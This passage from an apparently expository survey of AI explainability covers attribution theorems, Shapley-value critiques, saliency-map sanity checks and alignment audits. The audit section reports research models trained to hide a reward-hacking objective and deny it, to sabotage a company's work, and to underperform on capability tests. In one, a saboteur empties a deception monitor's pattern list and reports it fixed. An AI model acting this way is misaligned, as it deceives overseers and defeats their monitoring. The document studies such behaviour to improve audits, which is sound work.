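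They tried this on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, undergraduate grade average and entrance-exam score. One white student had a grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39 and a prediction slightly above the mean. They asked what would have made the prediction exactly average. Plain squared distance gave a grade average of 1.5 and almost the same exam score. The recommended distance left the grade average unchanged and lowered the exam score to 34. For another student, plain squared distance produced a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible.

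Both answers for the first student are guaranteed to be true of the network, but each covers only one alternative input. For the Black students in the example, the counterfactuals changed race to white, which proves that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant, because a change to something else may have been smaller. The method also uses no causal model, so it can produce a counterfactual in which someone's income rises while everything that usually goes with a higher income stays the same. A counterfactual is often the most useful of the three explanations for a refused applicant, but it is weak evidence for an auditor who wants to show that a model ignores race.

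### Why attribution scores cannot answer every question about a model

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows that inferring from a feature's score how the model's prediction would change if the feature changed can fail completely. People often make this inference when they take a positive score for age to mean that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older.

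The theorems cover any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline set of inputs. In the pneumonia example, the scores of +5 and −3 add up to the 2-point difference. A method is linear if each feature's score for a sum of models equals the sum of its scores for the individual models. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, moves from a reference input to the real one in small steps and adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature along the way.

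*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* examines what a user can infer from the scores about how the output changes as the input changes. In its test, the user sees the scores and chooses between two hypotheses, for example that the predicted risk rises with age near this patient or that it does not. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, a user relying on a complete and linear method may do no better than random guessing. Whatever rule she uses to read the scores, any increase in how often she detects a rise brings, in the worst case, at least as large an increase in false alarms on models where the risk doesn't rise.

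The idea behind the proof is visible with a single feature. Suppose, in another invented example, that patients are spread evenly over five ages and that two models predict these risks of death, in per cent:

| Age | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Model B | 13 | 13 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

Both models average 10 per cent, and both give a 60-year-old 12 per cent. Completeness therefore requires the score for age to be +2 in both. But for someone slightly older, model A predicts a higher risk and model B a lower one. The score is the prediction minus the average, and a flexible model's predictions can rise or fall around age 60 as long as its predictions at other ages keep the average the same. With more features, linearity allows the same argument to be applied to each piece of a model built as a sum of one-feature pieces.

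These are worst-case results, so trained networks may not usually behave like model B. A doctor who assumed that risk rises with age would mostly be right, but she would be relying on her own knowledge of ageing, and the +2 would have added nothing. That is a serious problem when checking whether a model has a wrong goal, because the check is meant to find where the model departs from what people expect. The theorems also cover the practical tasks of detecting features that the model should not rely on and advising people how to change a decision.

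Bilodeau and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by defining the question first and then choosing a method that answers it. For example, to learn whether the predicted risk rises with age, one can change the age, run the model again and compare the predictions. Repeating this for enough nearby ages gives a reliable answer, but only about the model. It does not show whether older patients really do worse, or whether the model will work on patients from somewhere else.

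The theorems don't cover LIME because its scores need not add up in the required way. A formula fitted to nearby ages would distinguish model A from model B but, unlike SHAP, would not explain why a 60-year-old's risk is above average.

Another impossibility result concerns features that carry nearly the same information. Suppose two blood tests almost always rise and fall together. One trained model may rely on the first test and an equally accurate model on the second. If a hospital retrains and gets the second model instead of the first, a feature ranking that is faithful to each model has to reverse, so it isn't stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every feature in order) in this situation. The core of the argument takes four lines, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified it.

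The proposed remedy averages the scores over many trained models, so the two tests come out about equal and the method no longer ranks one above the other. This seems an acceptable loss for a scientist looking for new information, because the order within such a pair was due to chance in training. A patient who wants to know what drove her own prediction loses more, because only one model made that prediction.

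### Scores that mislead about relevance

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use a logical definition of an explanation: a set of features that guarantees the prediction once their values are fixed, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. They found models in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value.

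A two-feature example from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, is small enough to check by hand:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction to explain is the one in the last row. When feature 1 equals 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2, so feature 1 alone determines the output and feature 2 is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only feature 1 is known, and 1.25 when only feature 2 is known. Learning feature 1 first therefore raises the average by 0.25, and learning it second lowers it by 0.25. These changes average to a Shapley value of zero for feature 1, while feature 2 gets 0.25.

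If this were a loan decision, an applicant who relied on the scores would focus on the one fact that cannot change the outcome on its own rather than the one that can.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, an irrelevant feature can get a higher Shapley value than a relevant one, however many features there are. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), an irrelevant feature has the largest score. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, show the same problem in models whose output really is a quantity, including smooth ones whose output cannot jump when the input changes slightly. This answers the possible objection that the early examples were artificial because they treated class labels as quantities.

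Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP that cites its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its part in discoveries published in leading journals. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. Others propose having subject experts check the scores, but Létoffé and colleagues consider such checks error-prone for complex models.

A better defence is that the two sides are measuring different things. Knowing feature 2 does change what someone should expect if she doesn't yet know feature 1, and 0.25 correctly measures that change. But it is a mistake to read the score as a measure of what the prediction depends on, although most people would read "importance" that way.

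Huang and Marques-Silva's group accepts part of this. Their later papers, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025), attribute the problem entirely to the choice of *v(S)*, not to Shapley's averaging. Their replacement sets *v(S)* to 1 if fixing the features in *S* guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the example above, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

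The repair is hard to apply to complex models, because checking whether a set of features guarantees a prediction takes impractically long. The group's software therefore checks only a sample of inputs, and the guarantee extends only to that sample. Létoffé and colleagues compared the software's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets and found that agreement varied widely. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement about the top features, the average was 0 for images of handwritten digits but 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. Their conclusion that there was essentially no correlation is therefore too strong. How much the choice of definition matters evidently depends on the model and the data.

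### Proving how accurate a network is from its mechanism

The guarantees so far concern single predictions. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an explanation of the algorithm a network has learned can support a proof of the whole network's accuracy. Such explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a network's algorithm from its weights.

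They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and one attention head, a component that decides how much each item of the input contributes to the output. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. They found from the weights that the head gives far more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates.

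A proof in their sense has two parts. One is a program that reads the network's weights and calculates a number *b*. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design,

accuracy ≥ b

The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs. The longest proof doesn't use the mechanism and runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which makes *b* exactly equal to the accuracy. Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip cases. If the explanation doesn't cover some part of the network, the proof has to use the worst case for that part.

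| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into its paths and check simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. It relies on a property of attention in these networks which ensures that a network that is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers is also right on related sequences with four. The third proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number. It is even shorter, but its guarantee is much lower because this description of attention is only approximately true, and the proof has to allow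 for the worst possible effect of whatever the description leaves out.

The last row of the table most clearly shows the value of understanding the network. Its refinement splits some components into an average and a small variation around it, so that the worst-case assumption applies only to the variation. The researchers knew this would help because they had seen that these components barely vary. The refinement doubled the guarantee with almost no extra computation. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was also tighter for networks that fitted the simplified account more closely. In the clearest case, this fit explained about 40 per cent of the differences in tightness between networks.

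This gives researchers an unusually strict test of faithfulness, because a plausible but false account of the mechanism cannot yield a high bound from a short proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations, whatever method produced them.

A proved bound on accuracy also comes close to meeting the goal of generalisability, since it covers inputs the network has never seen. However, the bound holds only for a stated distribution of inputs. Gross and colleagues could specify this distribution exactly for their task, with every sequence equally likely, but a hospital cannot write down the distribution of its future patients. A proof also would not reveal that a goal was wrong if someone had written that goal into the theorem. The pneumonia model could have had a certified accuracy at predicting deaths and still have been unsafe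 for deciding whom to admit. As for new information, Gross and colleagues say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

The main technical obstacle is noise, the many small irregularities in a network that have no explanation. In practice they largely cancel out, but a proof can't assume that they do. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's matrices separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The researchers suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why the errors cancel.

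Progress since then has come more from covering new kinds of network components than from covering larger networks. The original networks lacked the layers of simple units that normally follow attention in a transformer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives an explanation and a formal proof for such layers in networks that add numbers as on a clock face. Earlier work on the same task had left these layers as a black box.

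*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the key bottleneck as having to write a proof by hand for every model and task. It outlines how one could, in principle, build the proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that finds a shared dictionary of concepts across a network's layers. At each layer, the proof would multiply the accumulated error by the most that layer could amplify it, then add the error from the layer's own approximation. If ten layers could each double an error, the first layer's error would count about a thousandfold at the end, so the noise problem remains. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a related approach with a narrower goal. It uses tools from neural network verification to find the part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, and proves that this part stays faithful over a continuous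 range of inputs.

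## Tests with planted faults: can explanations reveal a wrong goal?

To test whether explanations can reveal a wrong goal, researchers can deliberately build a model with one, give its explanations to people or programs that do not know what the fault is, and count how often they find it.

### The design and its limits

Planting a fault in a model is the most direct way to test whether explanations help achieve aligned goals, because the experimenters know what the fault is. Nobody has a full list of what is wrong with an ordinary model. If a saliency map highlights something odd in an X-ray, the model may be faulty, the map may be unfaithful, or the odd feature may be a real medical sign. If the map looks sensible, the model may be sound or the map may have missed the fault.

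A good test also needs two comparisons. Some participants should see a sound model, to check for false alarms. Others should see the faulty model without an explanation, because its predictions alone may reveal the fault. Few of the experiments so far include both.

Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones, because experimenters need a fault strong enough to measure and participants expect that something may be wrong. Planting a fault in a language model can also leave traces. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that narrow extra training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, whereas a goal that emerged in some other way could be more spread out. A method that misses planted faults is therefore unlikely to find natural ones, but a method that finds planted faults may still fail in practice.

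### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues built the wolf and husky classifier, which Zerilli discusses, as an early test of this kind. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

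Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the parts of each image behind the prediction, and answered again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

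Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow. Afterwards 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The improvement is large, but nearly half the students had thought of snow without any help, and the two mistakes were a strong hint. The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. It also didn't show anyone a classifier that worked properly, so some of the loss of trust may have come from general suspicion.

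Ribeiro and colleagues also planted faults in models that classified product reviews as positive or negative. They added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other, but in the final test data it was equally common in both. They trained pairs of models whose validation scores were almost identical but whose test scores differed by at least five percentage points. A program simulated a user who distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on such features. Across 800 runs, the simulated user chose the better model more often with LIME than with a simpler method that removed influential words one at a time.

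The simulated user recognised an artificial feature on sight, much as the students recognised the snow. Neither test required noticing a fault that isn't obviously a fault, which may be the hardest part of the job.

### Do saliency maps depend on the model at all?

A saliency map can expose a fault in a model only if the map would have looked different without the fault. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of this minimal requirement.

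One check replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input until all are random, and redraws the map at each stage. Another version randomises only one layer at a time and leaves the others alone. A map that stays the same throughout can't depend on what the network learned.

The other check destroys the relationship between images and labels. The researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. If its saliency maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps don't explain how images relate to their labels.

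The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed both checks. So did GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from one of the network's later layers. Guided Backpropagation failed. It works back through the network like the plain gradient but discards negative contributions, and its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. A combination of Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM also failed.

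With Integrated Gradients, a person could still make out the bird in the map after several layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores remained similar. But the signs of the scores had become meaningless. When the researchers counted positive and negative scores separately, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies the gradient by the image, so the outline survives even if the gradient is noise.

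Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without a trained model. This output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. An edge detector often highlights the animal in a photograph, so an observer who saw a similar saliency map could easily conclude that the network was using the animal to make its prediction.

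These checks can rule a method out, but a method that passes them could still be wrong about what drives a prediction, even if its maps change completely when the weights do. Researchers still use the checks as a first test for new methods. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises its own image model in the same way and reports that its saliency maps change substantially.

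### Shortcuts that people expect and shortcuts they don't

Two later studies planted shortcuts in image classifiers and tested both the explanations and the people who used them. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), the researchers trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs, after pasting every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The classifier then got 97 per cent right on pictures of sky and bamboo that contained no animals, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut.

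The saliency maps highlighted the backgrounds. Their similarity to the expected map ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 across the 15 methods, on a scale where 1 means identical images. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers built the expected map partly from each method's own scores for the background alone. Against a stricter map, with all the weight on the background and none on the animal, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.7, and two scored below 0.1.

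The maps were less useful for other faults. The researchers mislabelled a tenth of the training images and compared each map with the one from a model that had learned the correct label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so the maps would hardly help anyone find the wrong labels.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw images of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings with three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on the background.

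Most participants noticed that the maps for the faulty model did not highlight what they had expected, but some still recommended it. As a group, they were far less decisive about it than about models with other faults. They firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels and one with a randomised top layer, but they did so because the predictions were wrong, and hardly used the maps. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied on the predictions partly because they could judge dog breeds for themselves. The result is still discouraging for the aim of aligned goals, because explanations matter most when the predictions look right.

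The 2022 follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues), studied the harder case in which the user has no reason to suspect a shortcut. In the main task, models estimated bone age from hand X-rays. The researchers added a signal to every image in one class, the children who had not reached puberty. The signal was a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight background blur. They repeated this with knee X-rays and dog photographs.

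They also checked that the models had learned the planted fault. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model had put in a different class, added the signal, and counted how often the model switched to the class associated with it. They counted a model as faulty if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time and as sound if it switched less than 10 per cent.

When the researchers already knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the saliency maps for the faulty bone-age model highlighted it fairly well, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81. But the maps also highlighted the tag for sound models that ignored it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61, so a user could wrongly conclude that a sound model relied on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, which has no obvious location for a map to highlight.

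A user who doesn't suspect the tag may only look at images without it. On those images, the maps of faulty and sound models were only weakly similar for three of the four methods, with scores between 0.32 and 0.42, so something about the explanations had changed. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown shortcut. This seems right in practice, because a user has only one model and can't compare its maps with those of a sound one, and a map of an image without a hospital tag would tell the user nothing about tags.

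*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of the conclusion. It proposes a measure that applies to every type of explanation and argues that some of them may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It, too, compares explanations of models with and without a shortcut. This can show that an explanation contains information about the fault, but a person still has to notice it.

The 2022 study tested that as well, with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model themselves. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. Some saw no explanation, and others saw one of three kinds. SmoothGrad averages saliency maps over many noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chose beforehand, such as stripes. A third method lists the training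 examples that most influenced a prediction. The median ratings were as follows.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model, and TCAV works only if someone has already thought of the right concept to test. SmoothGrad and TCAV helped people without a warning slightly, lowering their rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 while leaving the sound model at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and few companies would withdraw a product because its testers were undecided. The list of training examples lowered both ratings equally, which suggests that it made people more doubtful in general rather than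 helping them detect the fault.

The shortcut in the wolf experiment was visible, and anyone could recognise it as irrelevant. The later studies suggest that explanations are much better for confirming a suspected fault than for revealing one that nobody suspects.

### Hidden objectives in language models

A classifier that relies on snow has the wrong goal only in the limited sense that its outputs serve something other than the task. A language model can have a wrong goal in a fuller sense, for example by steering many different conversations towards the same end and denying it when asked. Investigating a model for such hidden or unintended behaviour is called an alignment audit.

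Marks and colleagues (2025) tested such audits as a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One group of researchers gave a language model a hidden objective, and auditors who didn't know what it was tried to find it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its answers are scored during training instead of giving better answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model to do this, then trained it not to disclose the objective when questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective.

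A chat model normally writes only the assistant's side of a conversation. In one technique, Marks and colleagues had it write the user's next message, because training the assistant to keep something secret may not affect what the model writes as the user. They also removed the chat format and had the model continue plain text. Auditors could also examine the model's internal workings using sparse autoencoders, which provide dictionaries of concepts.

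Four teams are too few to show how much any one tool contributed, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) avoids both problems by replacing the human auditors with AI agents, which can start from scratch as often as researchers like. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one investigation of a model with a planted problem, an agent used the interpretability tools to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then tested and confirmed this.

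A single agent found the hidden objective from the original game 13 per cent of the time. Agents tended to stick to an early idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic reports that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning.

This is some of the best evidence that looking inside a model can add to questioning it. But it comes from one model with one objective, and the researchers developed their agents on the same game they used to test them. The agents also lost track of long investigations in ways a person would not, so a tool that helped them might not help human auditors as much. An outside auditor often lacks access to the training data, which would rule out one of the two tools that mattered most.

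### AuditBench: 56 models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench because results from a few test models were weak evidence about audits in general. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with publicly available weights. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and another writes programs that contain the answers to their tests instead of solving the problem.

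The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some copies of the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the behaviour had appeared. Many of the resulting models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder training used only examples of suitable replies, while the stricter training also penalised confessions. Combining the two ways of planting with the two ways of suppressing confessions gives four versions of each behaviour.

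The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them to be right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

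| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and writing the start of the model's reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries from a general-purpose auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

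The three best tools don't look inside the model. They were no better than chat when the agent had to think of its own prompts, because the agent often used them badly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. The tools did better than chat when a second language model supplied many varied prompts at once.

The five tools that use the model's internals had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group, the models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. They made little difference on models trained on conversations, and did about four percentage points worse than chat alone on models given the stricter training.

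Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of models, but they helped considerably on at least one individual model, which expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The active dictionary entries concerned AI governance and criticism of governments, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. An explanation should help with an unsuspected fault in this way, by suggesting what to ask about. But two of the tools that work from the outside succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model, and another internal tool, a language model trained to describe activations in words, succeeded in 14.

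Sometimes the agent had relevant evidence but could not use it. On a model that wrote the expected test answers into its programs, the sparse autoencoder found a closely related entry about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering the model towards honesty did worse, because it made the model report faults it did not have, which the agent then investigated. People in the image experiments had similar trouble, as a map could show the right thing without leading them to the right conclusion.

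Text completion may have succeeded partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviours. It found up to 86.6 per cent of them in models trained on documents, probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write similar ones when it continues plain text. A wrong goal that arose naturally would seldom be described in 40,000 training documents. On the hardest group, the models trained on conversations and given the stricter training against confession, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse.

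AuditBench also measures only detection. Every one of its models has a planted behaviour, so a high score doesn't show that a tool would clear a sound model. The agent's ten guesses make this more important, because people would soon stop listening to an auditor who reported ten suspicions about every model.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already become less optimistic about sparse autoencoders. In research notes from 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that the team had invested heavily in the technique but had no list of a model's "true" concepts to check it against. So the team decided to test whether it could do something useful better than existing methods.

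The task was to detect harmful intent in the prompts that people send to a chat model, including prompts with a jailbreak, which is extra text meant to get around the model's safety training. The existing method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations fitted to separate prompts that researchers had labelled harmful from those they had labelled harmless. The rival method used a weighted sum of a few entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary instead. Smith and colleagues expected those entries to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a probe that uses a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn an accidental pattern.

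The ordinary probe did better instead, and was nearly perfect even on jailbreaks that were not in its training data. A probe based on a single dictionary entry could not fit the training examples. A probe based on about 20 entries could fit them and worked on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when it was given only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

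The team then gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but did not abandon them. Smith and colleagues still expect them to be useful for exploring mysterious behaviour in a model, and cite the audit by Marks and colleagues as an example. They had also used an autoencoder this way themselves, and found that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. A probe could have learned to recognise punctuation instead of intent, so they removed the differences before running the comparison.

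*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could identify accidental patterns like this one about as well. This weakens what might seem to be the best argument for the technique, that it exposed a shortcut nobody had suspected. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team's informal account of the research, describes how they repeatedly got promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare them with.

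A linear probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is meant to detect, so it is a natural choice for detecting harmful prompts but can't help an auditor who doesn't know what she is looking for. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary of concepts doesn't need that knowledge, so the probing results are weaker evidence against using sparse autoencoders to explore a model. AuditBench is more relevant to audits because its agent didn't know the planted behaviour either, and its results were also mostly disappointing.

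### Whether behavioural tests are enough

These results support the objection that auditors don't need to explain a model's internals if they can discover a wrong goal by questioning the model and watching what it does. Anthropic found that one of its agents uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, although a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

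In a stronger test, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They also prepared two versions without this training. An automated program ran about 2,100 test conversations with each of the five models, and a researcher who didn't know which was which had two hours to study the results.

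He identified all five correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97 per cent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 per cent for the other two models. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a program that monitors other AI systems for deception. The saboteur emptied the list of patterns that the program looked for and reported that the program was fixed. Because the experiment included sound models, it also shows that the method did not flag every model as a saboteur, which AuditBench cannot show.

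The automated program exposed only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were obscured by averages and summaries of thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found these examples by reading the transcripts with the most alarming scores. The main difficulty was again noticing the evidence, although this test involved no explanation of the model's internals.

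The result matters in practice because Anthropic runs this kind of audit before it releases a model. It has cited its audits of Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models as evidence that these models are unlikely to sabotage its work. The experiment tested a lighter, behavioural version of the same procedure.

Defenders of interpretability can reply that these saboteurs were easy to detect. Treutlein and colleagues did not train them to conceal their sabotage, and one wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal" was to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues say that future tests should include models that hide their misalignment or recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass any number of behavioural tests, but its activations might still differ. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which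 auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming on tests of their abilities.

The reply is sound in principle, but there is little evidence for it. AuditBench included models trained to conceal their behaviour, and the better they were at this, the less the internal tools helped. Sheshadri and colleagues think the tools may help more as auditing agents improve, since much of the trouble lay in how a small model used them.

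They cite a more encouraging result for internal evidence from Minder and colleagues (2025). An agent that compared a model's activations before and after extra training identified what the training was about significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model. An auditor needs the earlier version of the model to use this method, which also benefits from the readable traces that narrow training leaves behind.

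## Experiments with people: do explanations help them judge predictions?

A supervisor usually deals with one prediction at a time. A doctor may have to decide whether to act on a prediction that a patient probably has pneumonia, or a loan officer on a prediction that an applicant will probably default. If explanations serve the goal of justified predictions, they should help people tell good predictions from bad ones. Researchers test this using cases whose answers they already know.

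### Why accuracy alone can mislead

In a typical experiment, some participants decide alone, others also see a model's prediction, and others see the prediction with an explanation. To measure the effect of the explanation itself, researchers have to compare the last two groups, because comparing people who get an explanation with people who work alone measures the combined effect of the prediction and the explanation.

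The obvious measure in these experiments is accuracy, the share of people's decisions that are correct. Many researchers also measure reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) define over-reliance as the share of a model's wrong predictions that people accept. Under-reliance means rejecting correct predictions, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both mistakes.

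An invented example shows why both scores matter. A model gives advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Each case has only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the case right. Without an explanation, people accept 75 per cent of the right advice and 40 per cent of the wrong advice. With an explanation, they accept 90 per cent of the right advice and 70 per cent of the wrong advice.

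| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 72 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

With the explanation, people's accuracy rises from 72 to 78 per cent, but they become worse at distinguishing good advice from bad. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice falls from 35 percentage points to 20. The explanation has only made them more likely to accept advice, which raises their accuracy because the model is usually right. Someone who accepted every prediction would score 80 per cent.

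Much of the early evidence in favour of explanations may have this weakness. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, examined eight earlier studies in which explained predictions had improved people's performance. In all eight, the AI alone would have done better than the people it helped. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 51 per cent right unaided and 75 per cent with the AI's explained predictions, but the AI alone got 87 per cent.

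### When people and the AI are equally good

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that people would gain little by accepting its answers blindly. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and a larger one for a high overall score. On the reviews, the larger bonus started above 90 per cent, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI.

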